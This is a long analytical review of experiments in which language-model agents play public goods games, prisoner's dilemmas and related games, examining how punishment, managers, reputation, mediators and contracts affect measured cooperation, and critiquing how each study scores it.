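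These experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains their conflicting results. For example, Camera and colleagues' participants took turns helping, while Martínez-Martínez and Normann's chose at the same time. But a designer who replaces a range of options with just two can't assume that cooperation will stay the same, or predict whether it will rise or fall. The direction is even less certain for language models, because none of these experiments tested them.

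### Counting any contribution as cooperation

Even when agents can choose among many actions, a researcher may reduce those actions to two categories when measuring cooperation. Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributes more than zero, so an agent that gives one of its 20 tokens counts the same as one that gives all 20.

A study published in August 2026 extends a five-agent public goods game with institutions found in human organisations. One agent can serve as manager. Workers see only the group's total contribution, but the manager sees what each agent gave and can spend tokens to punish or reward individuals. In some versions the agents elect a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private offers. In others the manager is permanent or the job rotates.

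The twelve experiments mostly add or change one institution at a time. Apart from how the manager is chosen, Seyedin and colleagues vary:

- whether the agents are copies of one model or a mixture;
- whether they can send public messages, private messages, both or neither;
- whether the manager can punish, reward or do both;
- whether the job pays a salary or costs tokens;
- who finds out about punishments;
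- what agents know or believe about the other players.

A game lasts 20 rounds, and every agent's prompt tells it to maximise its own total earnings.

In the simplest condition, five copies of the same model play with no manager and no messages. Seyedin and colleagues ran this condition twice, once as a baseline and once in their messaging experiment. The table shows the share of decisions they counted as cooperative and the average number of tokens contributed.

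| Model | Baseline score | Baseline tokens | Score in messaging experiment | Tokens in messaging experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 99.5% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 55.5% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 | 97% | 9.7 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 | 4.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a perfect score while giving half of its tokens. If all five agents give 10 of their 20 tokens, the pot holds 50, which is multiplied to 80. Each agent gets 16 back and ends with 26, including the 10 it kept. Each would have had 20 if nobody had given anything and 32 if everyone had given everything, so the group gains only 6 of the 12 tokens per agent that cooperation could have added.

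If everyone gives c tokens, each agent ends with 20 + 0.6c. At one token each, the agents would end with 20.6 and capture only 5% of the possible gain, but their score would still be 100%. If the researchers had required contributions of more than half of the tokens, Claude's score would have been 0%, assuming it gave exactly 10 every time.

The threshold also distorts comparisons between models because the score measures only how often they cooperate. In the baseline, Gemini scored four points below Claude but gave two more tokens per round. DeepSeek scored 36 points below Claude but gave only 1.56 fewer tokens per round. It cooperated less often than Claude but more generously, giving about 13 tokens on average when it contributed.

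A score that has reached 100% can't show improvement either. Claude's cooperation rate stayed at 100% even when the amount it gave changed. It doubled its contribution to 20 tokens when agents could send public messages, and Claude workers gave 10 tokens under a Qwen manager but nearly 20 under a Grok manager.

Seyedin and colleagues report average contributions alongside the scores. Counting any positive contribution as cooperation shows how often agents free ride completely, but it is a poor measure of how much the group benefits, which in this game is proportional to the tokens given. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) instead reports the share of tokens given. Its agents gave about 60% of their money when they could see one another's contributions and about 35% when they couldn't. If every agent gave something, counting any positive contribution as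 cooperation would have made both figures 100% and hidden the effect.

The two runs in the table used the same rules, but Gemini's score fell by 40 points from the baseline to the messaging experiment, while DeepSeek's rose by 33. Each model's average contribution moved in the same direction as its score, so the threshold doesn't explain the changes. Five or fewer trials per condition may be too few to average out such swings. For these two models, a change of 30 or 40 points after adding an institution could be partly chance.

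Seyedin and colleagues use another threshold, counting a promise as broken when the gap between the promised and actual contribution exceeds five tokens or 25% of the promised amount. An agent that promises 20 tokens and gives 15 has kept its word, while one that promises 4 and gives 2 has broken it, even though the first falls short by more tokens. The researchers chose the margin to allow for rounding and vague promises, which is sensible, but small changes in the reported rate of broken promises could depend on where they set it.

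### Cooperation as a pattern of movement

In some sandboxes no single action means "cooperate". In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied grid worlds in which agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In one, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. The only actions were moving, turning and firing, so the researchers had to define cooperation in terms of an agent's whole policy, the rule it had learned for choosing actions in each situation. They judged policies by how often the agent fired. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce.

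This measure also needs a threshold for how much firing makes an agent a defector. It can miss other kinds of selfishness. For example, an agent that never fires but always reaches the apples first counts as cooperative, even if its partner gets nothing.

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games first released in 2021, mostly avoids having to label actions as cooperative or not. It measures the average reward that trained agents earn when placed among unfamiliar partners. This works for many games without a separate definition of cooperation for each, but agents can earn a high reward by exploiting their partners as well as by working with them.

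Researchers now put language models in similar worlds. In one environment in *COOP²* (2026), agents coordinate by choosing where to move, when to wait and which block to push. Some tasks need several agents in the right places at once. Another environment adds actions such as collecting resources, placing objects and sharing tools. Some of its resources can be collected only if enough agents take part.

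Counting only "share", the action in that list that looks cooperative, would miss much of the cooperation. An agent that chooses "do nothing" is helping if it is waiting beside a resource for its partner to arrive, but not if its partner is waiting elsewhere. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know where the other agents were, what the task required and, ideally, what would have happened if the agent had moved.

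Grid worlds are harder to score than two-choice games, because the designer of a two-choice game decides what counts as cooperation before the first round. But grid worlds also give agents more ways to surprise the experimenter.

### A narrow choice as a control

Experimenters often have a good reason to offer only two actions. Capraro and Vanzo, in *The power of moral words* (2019), tested whether a single word could change how people divide money. Participants either took 50 cents for themselves or left it to someone else, and only the verb describing the choice varied. The generous option was chosen by 5% of participants when it was described as choosing to "boost" the other person, compared with 29% when it was described as choosing not to "steal". A sliding scale would have required rewording the whole range of choices, making it harder to attribute the difference to one verb.

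The same defence applies to studies of language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents can only attack or do nothing. Chupilkin changes one feature of the game at a time and does not claim that the results carry over to real states. If two conditions share the same actions, the list of actions can't by itself explain a difference between them. Limiting a claim to that difference is much safer than claiming that a model is generally cooperative or aggressive.

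Camera and colleagues found that finer choices helped strangers but made no difference to fixed pairs. The measured gap between strangers and pairs would therefore be different with two choices than with thirteen, even if both groups played under identical rules. It is safest to name the two choices when making a claim about a two-choice experiment, and a second run with a wider set would show whether the result depends on them.

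## Whether agents can punish or reward each other

In a basic public goods game, an agent can respond to a free rider only by giving less itself, which also hurts the members who gave. Costly punishment lets an agent pay to reduce the payoff of one particular agent, usually after seeing what each member of the group gave. Many designers also let agents pay to reward one another.

Punishment differs from an ordinary attack in that the punisher loses points. DeepMind's apple-gathering agents lost no points by firing their beam, and they had the apples to themselves while their target was out of the game, so they could gain by firing at a partner that had done nothing wrong. An agent that punishes a free rider loses points immediately, while the whole group benefits if the free rider then starts giving. Each member would therefore prefer somebody else to do the punishing, which is known as the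 second-order free-rider problem.

### How much punishment is enough

In the five-agent public goods game, an agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6 tokens. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the punished agent, the other agents must spend five to deter it. An agent that keeps only half its tokens gains 6.8, so spending three is enough.

If the punished agent gives all 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other four receives 6.4 of them. An agent that paid the full five tokens for the punishment would already be 1.4 tokens ahead, but one that let another agent pay would be 6.4 ahead, so all four have a reason to wait. In the last round, punishment can't increase later giving, so a self-interested agent won't pay for it. By backward induction, self-interested agents that know when the game ends should never punish, and the threat of punishment should have no effect.

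One way around this problem is to have a single agent do the punishing. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, a manager can spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment. Spending five tokens on a full free rider is enough to deter it, so the manager can deter two in this way but not three. If all four workers keep everything and the manager splits its budget evenly, each worker loses 7.5 tokens but is still 6.1 tokens better off than if it had given.

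A manager can deter more workers with the same budget by announcing the order in which it will punish them. The first two workers on the list know they will be punished for free riding, so they contribute. The third and fourth then know that the budget is still available to punish them, so they contribute too. This works only if the workers follow the reasoning and believe the manager.

Rewards use up the budget faster than punishments. A successful threat of punishment uses no tokens, because nobody has to be punished, but a manager that relies on rewards has to reward every worker that gives, in every round. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, each token of reward adds three to the recipient's payoff, so five tokens are enough to make giving worthwhile. Rewarding four workers would still take 20 tokens a round, twice the manager's separate reward budget.

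### People punish even when it doesn't pay

People do not behave as backward induction predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new random group each round and so had little to gain from improving anyone's behaviour.

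| Average tokens given | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Giving rose as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended. Among students in fixed groups, 82.5% gave everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it.

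The students punished far more than deterrence required. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. A free rider among three full givers earns 44 tokens instead of 32, so three points would remove 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 gained. In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. At that rate, this free rider would lose about 30 tokens.

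These results contradict the rules view if everyone is selfish, but fit it much better if some people are willing to pay to punish and selfish people expect them to. Fehr and Gächter propose such a mixture, with conditional cooperators who also keep contributing once punishment has made the free riders contribute. The wording of the instructions probably doesn't explain the results, since it described punishment neutrally as assigning points.

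Small changes to the rules can undo the effect of punishment. Nikiforakis based an experiment on Fehr and Gächter's but let people punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell about as quickly as they did with no punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported in 2008 that some participants punished people who had given generously, and that this was much more common in some societies than in others. A high contributor who expects to be punished has less reason to keep giving.

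People may also choose to join groups where members can punish each other. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants could move between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly 93% had chosen it by the end.

### Language models mostly choose rewards

In an early experiment with language models in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes found that the effect of punishment depended on the model, as the model view predicts. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources so that another receives a larger amount, and the most successful agents passed their strategies on to later generations. Adding costly punishment raised the scores of groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not those of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

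*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapted the 2006 experiment for seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, agents first chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to give to that group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on reward added one token to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment removed three. The reported payoffs imply that agents in the other group also received the extra 20 tokens, so joining the group with sanctions didn't increase an agent's income. Agents couldn't send messages, and the prompt gave them no goal.

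| | Tokens given | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% at the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
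| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B gave about as much as people did and punished about once for every 17 rewards. GPT-4o almost never punished.

Punishment lowered these groups' payoffs. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, agents that gave as much as Llama's would have earned about 51 tokens a round instead of 46.8. GPT-4o's agents gave five fewer tokens than Llama's and still earned more. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini's agents gave 12.6 tokens on average, which would seem moderately successful in a study that measured only contributions. But they ended with 37 tokens, fewer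 than the 40 they would have had if nobody had given or punished anything.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, and these models have the five lowest averages in the table. However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. This trend is weak evidence because the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI.

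The models behaved differently under identical rules, which supports the view that the differences come from the models themselves. In a follow-up test, the researchers varied the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained, so the original wording is less likely to have caused it.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about punishment itself. Agents chose their own groups, so those that chose the group without sanctions may already have intended to give little. O1-mini made 72% of its decisions in that group, and once justified giving nothing by saying that nobody there could enforce cooperation. It might have given more if the experimenters had placed it in the other group.

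The choice of group also changed the incentive to free ride, because the program divided each pot only among the agents in that group. With all seven together, an agent gained 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. In a group of two, it gained only 4. An agent alone in a group earned 1.6 tokens for each one it gave, so giving everything maximised its own payoff, although the score counted it as a high contributor.

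### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a four-player public goods game with and without punishment. In the version with punishment, agents could pay one token after each round to remove three from another player. Teo reports that punishment raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. It lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

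Some models also punished the wrong agents. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that had contributed more received more punishment. The 32-billion-parameter version mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Retaliation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next.

Teo then changed only the word for the sanction, leaving its cost and effect the same. The table shows the average number of tokens given in the last round.

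| Model size | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Teo's main results match the "deduction" column. Because harsher words did not consistently reduce contributions, Teo attributes the fall to the sanction's economic cost rather than its name. But at 14 billion parameters, changing the name moved contributions by almost five tokens, more than twice the largest fall in the main results. At 7 billion, a "fee" slightly raised contributions. Either the wording matters for reasons largely unrelated to how harsh it sounds, or the results are too noisy to support conclusions about a change of one or two tokens.

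A more basic problem is that the agents may not have been warned about punishment. Teo says the draft includes every prompt the agents received, and none of the prompts for choosing a contribution mentions that others may punish afterwards. If the list is complete, agents had to work out the threat from unexplained losses in their earnings, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students knew the punishment rules before they gave anything. Teo's experiment would then show how models respond to being punished without warning, rather than whether they respond to a threat.

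The program also treated any punishment decision it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so agents may have tried to punish more often than the data show.

### A manager with the power to punish

Seyedin and colleagues are much more optimistic, interpreting their results as enforcement turning defectors into cooperators, though less reliably for Qwen Plus. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating.

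However, the groups with a manager could also send messages, unlike the baseline groups. In a separate experiment with messages but no manager, Grok contributed in 95% of decisions and Qwen in 62%. Compared with those figures, adding a manager raised Grok's rate by five points and changed Qwen's by between −6 and +14 points. Changes this small could be due to chance, given how much some rates varied between runs of the same condition.

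Groups of different models provide a better test because they could send messages whether or not they had a manager. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each leaving out one of their six models. With an elected manager, every group contributed in 99–100% of decisions.

| Model left out | Score without a manager | Change from the same group with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 99.5% | −0.5 points |
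| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.5% | −12.5 |
| Grok 3 | 85.5% | −13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | −19.5 |

Removing the manager made almost no difference unless Qwen was present. This supports both the rules view and the model view, because the effect of the rule depended on which models were in the group. This result is the paper's best evidence that a manager matters, although Seyedin and colleagues ran each group without a manager only twice.

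The results also suggest that a group can keep one defector contributing without a manager, but not two. Four copies of Claude kept Qwen contributing, with a group score of 99.5%. But the group without Grok scored only 85.5%, even though Qwen was the only member that had usually defected on its own. If the other four always contributed, that score means Qwen contributed in only about 28% of rounds. Which other models are in the group seems to matter, as well as the number of defectors.

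Even where a manager helps, something other than punishment may be the reason. In another experiment, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. Qwen workers contributed in 91–95% of decisions, and the results list no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings. But the threat of punishment could have worked so well that managers never had to carry it out.

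The zero for rewards is harder to believe. One group gained 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds, but full contributions from all five agents can produce only 1,200. Under the game's rules, rewards are the only plausible source of the other 320. If managers were giving rewards, workers may have contributed to earn them rather than to avoid punishment. Seyedin and colleagues describe managers that can only punish and managers that can only reward, but none of their twelve experiments compares the two.

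The manager may not have faced the second-order problem either. The payoff formula subtracts what the manager spends on sanctions from its earnings, but the printed instructions describe only a budget and what each token does to the target. A manager could reasonably have treated punishment as free. The salary in the other version doesn't solve the problem, since the manager receives its five tokens whether or not it punishes anyone.

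Seyedin and colleagues also varied who learned about punishments. In the open version, all agents saw who lost tokens and the manager's reasons. In the hidden version, only the target was told. In the anonymous version, the target saw its loss but no explanation. Grok broke 0% of its promises in the open version, 2.6% in the hidden one and 4.3% in the anonymous one. Claude broke 0%, 0.6% and 2.0%, respectively. Gemini's rate was highest in the hidden version, at 11.3%, compared with 7.3% in the anonymous one.

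Only the manager could punish, so targets could guess who had punished them even in the anonymous version. The figures measure honesty rather than contributions, so they don't show whether anonymity weakened the threat of punishment.

### Why these experiments disagree

The three public goods experiments gave agents different information and compared them with different alternatives.

| | Who could punish | Did agents know before giving? | What was the comparison? |
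|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Every member of the group with sanctions | Yes | A group without sanctions, which agents could choose |
| Teo | Every player | Apparently not | The same game without punishment |
| Seyedin and colleagues, Grok and Qwen | One manager | Yes | A game without a manager or messages |

The experiments also used different models, which punished in different ways. Teo's smaller models often punished generous agents, which could make giving less attractive. The models tested by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly rewarded other agents. The high contributions in their experiment are therefore compatible with the small declines in Teo's. Neither experiment measured how much a language model gives when it knows that other agents will reliably punish free riding.

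A designer could test whether a model's giving depends on whether free riding pays by having scripts do the punishing. The scripts would remove 12 tokens from any agent that kept all 20 in one version of the game, and 15 in the other. Every agent would see the rules before giving. In the five-agent game, a self-interested agent should free ride at 12 and give at 15. If a model gave the same amount in both versions, its choice would not depend on whether free riding paid. Replacing the word "punishment" with "deduction" would separately test the effect of the wording.

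### Punishing agents that fail to punish

Another possible answer to the second-order problem is to punish those who leave the punishing to others. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied this idea in a mathematical model in 1992. Agents do better to punish a free rider if being punished for letting it off would hurt them more than punishing it does. The same mechanism can enforce almost any behaviour, including a harmful one, as long as agents who don't enforce it can expect punishment.

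Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried a version with eight agents running on Llama 3. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill equally, so anyone who ordered an expensive meal passed part of the cost to the others. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

- order cheaply and punish those who don't;
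- order cheaply but never punish;
- order expensively until punished, then order cheaply;
- order cheaply, punish those who don't, and punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, agents could switch to another agent's strategy, and a formula made them more likely to copy an agent that was doing better. When the prompt gave no point values for punishment, the strategy of starting with expensive meals took over. When punishment took one point from the punisher and three or six from the target, the two punishing strategies took over instead.

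Much of this result follows from the design, so it supports the rules view less strongly than it appears to. The agents carried out their assigned strategies almost perfectly, and the formula determined which strategies spread. The agents never had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile. There were also only six simulations, one for each combination of two starting groups and three penalty settings.

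### Punishment without a stated payoff formula

In all the public goods games above, agents could calculate their payoffs from the rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) withheld the information needed to do this. Ten agents fished from a shared lake and chose an effort between 0 and 1 each round. They knew how much fish they needed to survive, but not how effort turned into fish or how quickly the lake recovered. They could see each other's efforts and total payoffs, pay to punish one other agent, and vote on a rule for the community.

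The score was the number of rounds before the fish ran out or the first agent starved, up to a limit of 50. Fishing less was therefore not always cooperative. When fish were plentiful, some groups that began with unselfish instructions caught too little and starved.

In the lake that recovered quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached the round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted around 30 rounds. Differences between models accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival. The agents' starting instructions, such as preserving the lake for future generations or catching as much as possible, accounted for only about 2%. This supports the view that the model matters more than the wording of its instructions, at least for this kind of instruction. In the lake that recovered slowly, differences between models accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

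Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of punishment only with simple rule-based agents, for which the listed cost of punishing was zero. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the fish ran out faster. With language models, they instead removed the vote on a shared rule, the information about other agents' results, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16 rounds on average, compared with 27 for groups that had the vote but not the information. Voting seems to have helped these agents, but punishment was available in every version, so the effect of punishment on them is unknown.

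## Adding repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts to the same game

Studies of punishment are hard to compare because each used its own game, models and prompts. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem in the CoopEval benchmark by giving the same models the same games under several sets of rules, so a change in cooperation must come from the added rules or from how the models handle them.

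### The CoopEval experiment

The benchmark has four social dilemmas. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which three players each give one token or nothing and the multiplier is 1.5. The other two are less familiar:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus two, and the other gets it minus two. The pair does best if both name 5, but each can gain by going one lower than the other, all the way down to 2.
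- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, while the owner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor pays in and the owner shares, they get 10 points each. If the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In most conditions they ran every possible combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They labelled the moves A0 and A1 and left out the names of the games. They then added one of four features to each game:

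- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but agents see their new partner's recent history. A longer version also shows the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** agents can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance.
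- **Contracts:** agents can sign an agreement that moves points between them depending on what they do.

Each agent wrote its own proposal for the mediator's plan or the contract, then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The program selected the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Agents could delegate to the mediator or sign the contract only after this selection.

The instruction to maximise their own points may also have affected the agents' choices. Pal and colleagues added a similar sentence to their repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had mostly cooperated without it but defected almost every time with it. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. CoopEval therefore measures how well agents cooperate when told to be selfish, and the same models might cooperate more in the original games without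 that instruction.

### How a contract or a mediator removes the dilemma

CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma gives 3 points to a lone defector, 0 to a lone cooperator, 2 to each player if both cooperate, and 1 to each if both defect. If both players sign a contract that makes any defector give the other player 2 points, the transfers cancel out when both defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
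|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2, other 2 | you 2, other 1 |
| **You defect** | you 1, other 2 | you 1, other 1 |

Under the contract, a player earns 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 point in the original game. Self-interested players also have a reason to sign, since two players who would otherwise defect can each get 2 points instead of 1.

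The contract takes effect only if everyone signs. This condition matters because players can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only commit to payments independently, as Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005. In some other games, payments can even do harm. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work on games that have an efficient outcome but where every equilibrium with payments is inefficient.

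A mediator can solve the same dilemma without transferring points between players. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows your points.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

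Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. But the mediator's plan has to depend on whether both players delegate. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player could defect directly against a delegating partner and get 3 points.

In the three-player public goods game, the mediator should cooperate only if all three players delegate. If it also cooperated when only two delegated, the third could refuse and get 2 points instead of 1.5. Under this rule, one unreliable agent can stop the whole group from cooperating.

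### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium in these dilemmas. Repetition and reputation do so only if the chance of another round is high enough.

The full result for reputation depends on agents seeing the longer history. An agent that sees only that its partner defected last round can't tell whether the partner exploited a cooperator or punished a defector. If both acts damage an agent's reputation equally, it has less reason to punish. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes the same distinction in older models of reputation. In some of these models, an agent's reputation depends only on its own actions, while in others it also depends on whom the agent was dealing with.

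With the shorter history, the proven result is weaker. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that agents would rather not carry out. This weaker result also applies to the repetition and reputation games in the experiments, because agents saw only the last three rounds.

The theorem also allows cooperation to fail, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four features. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract if nobody else will sign, or by delegating if its partner is going to defect directly. If agents are self-interested, the rules view therefore predicts that cooperation becomes possible, but not how often it will happen.

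### How much each feature helped

The researchers rescaled average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column below shows their overall averages, and the other columns apply the same scale to their results for each game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added feature | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
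| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, shorter history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The rise under contracts supports the rules view, but the scores don't measure quite the same thing in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, they equal the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, the two players' total depends only on whether the investor pays in, so an owner who keeps everything doesn't lower the score. In the traveller's dilemma, the total depends only on the lower of the two numbers the players name.

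The ranking also changes from game to game. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game, but much worse in the public goods game. In the stag hunt, the order almost reversed. Agents averaged 4.96 points out of a possible 5 under reputation with the shorter history, compared with 4.79 under repetition, 4.71 under mediation, 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 with no added feature. A record of past play may be a simpler way to give agents enough confidence in their partners than a contract, which barely helped GPT-4o and Qwen.

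### What happens when successful models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most, so Tewolde and colleagues also calculated how the mix of models would change. They started with equal shares of all six and repeatedly increased the shares of those that scored best against the current mix.

Without any added feature, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because the occasional cooperators died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the average to between 0.99 and 1.00. The researchers didn't run this calculation for reputation, where partners change every round.

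The rise came entirely from the changing mix of models, because the calculation reused payoffs from the earlier matches and no model changed its behaviour. For example, the score in the repeated public goods game rose from 0.33 to 0.99 once groups consisted mostly of models that cooperated with each other. The low original score therefore partly reflects which models the researchers grouped together. The result could also change if they added a model trained to exploit the others, since selection only changes the shares of models already in the test.

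### Does the chance of another round matter?

In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the score showed no clear trend as the chance of another round rose. It was 0.86 at 70%, 0.77 at 80% and 0.84 at 90%. In the reputation version with the shorter history, cooperation fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance rose.

All three values are high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium in the repeated game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested a wider range of values. It entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round.

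| Chance that the match ends | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points now and can lose 2 in every later round. If the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, the expected loss is 6 points. At 75%, it is only 0.67 points, less than the gain from defecting. Gemini responded to this difference as a self-interested player should, but GPT-4o mini did not.

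The contrast is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and successful agents multiplied between phases, so the models' partners changed too. At 75%, most matches lasted only a round or two, so the figures mostly reflect each model's first moves.

Pal and colleagues also found that models differed in their response when the chance of stopping rose from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change. With the payoffs used, however, the expected gain and loss from defecting are exactly equal at 50%, so a higher value would have been a stronger test of the two models that didn't respond.

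### Why equally powerful rules gave unequal results

In theory, a contract and a good enough reputation system can both produce full cooperation. One difference between the mechanisms is how much an agent has to assume about other agents. Under a signed contract like the one above, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Delegating to a good mediator is never worse than the alternatives. With repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to cooperate in return, and with reputation it has to expect this from strangers.

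The models' explanations fit this account. In the reputation games, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, a much larger share than with the other features. The models also punished defection, defecting against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. They did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The longer history made things worse, though in theory it should have helped. It appeared in the prompt as a nested list of matches within matches, which may have been hard for the models to use.

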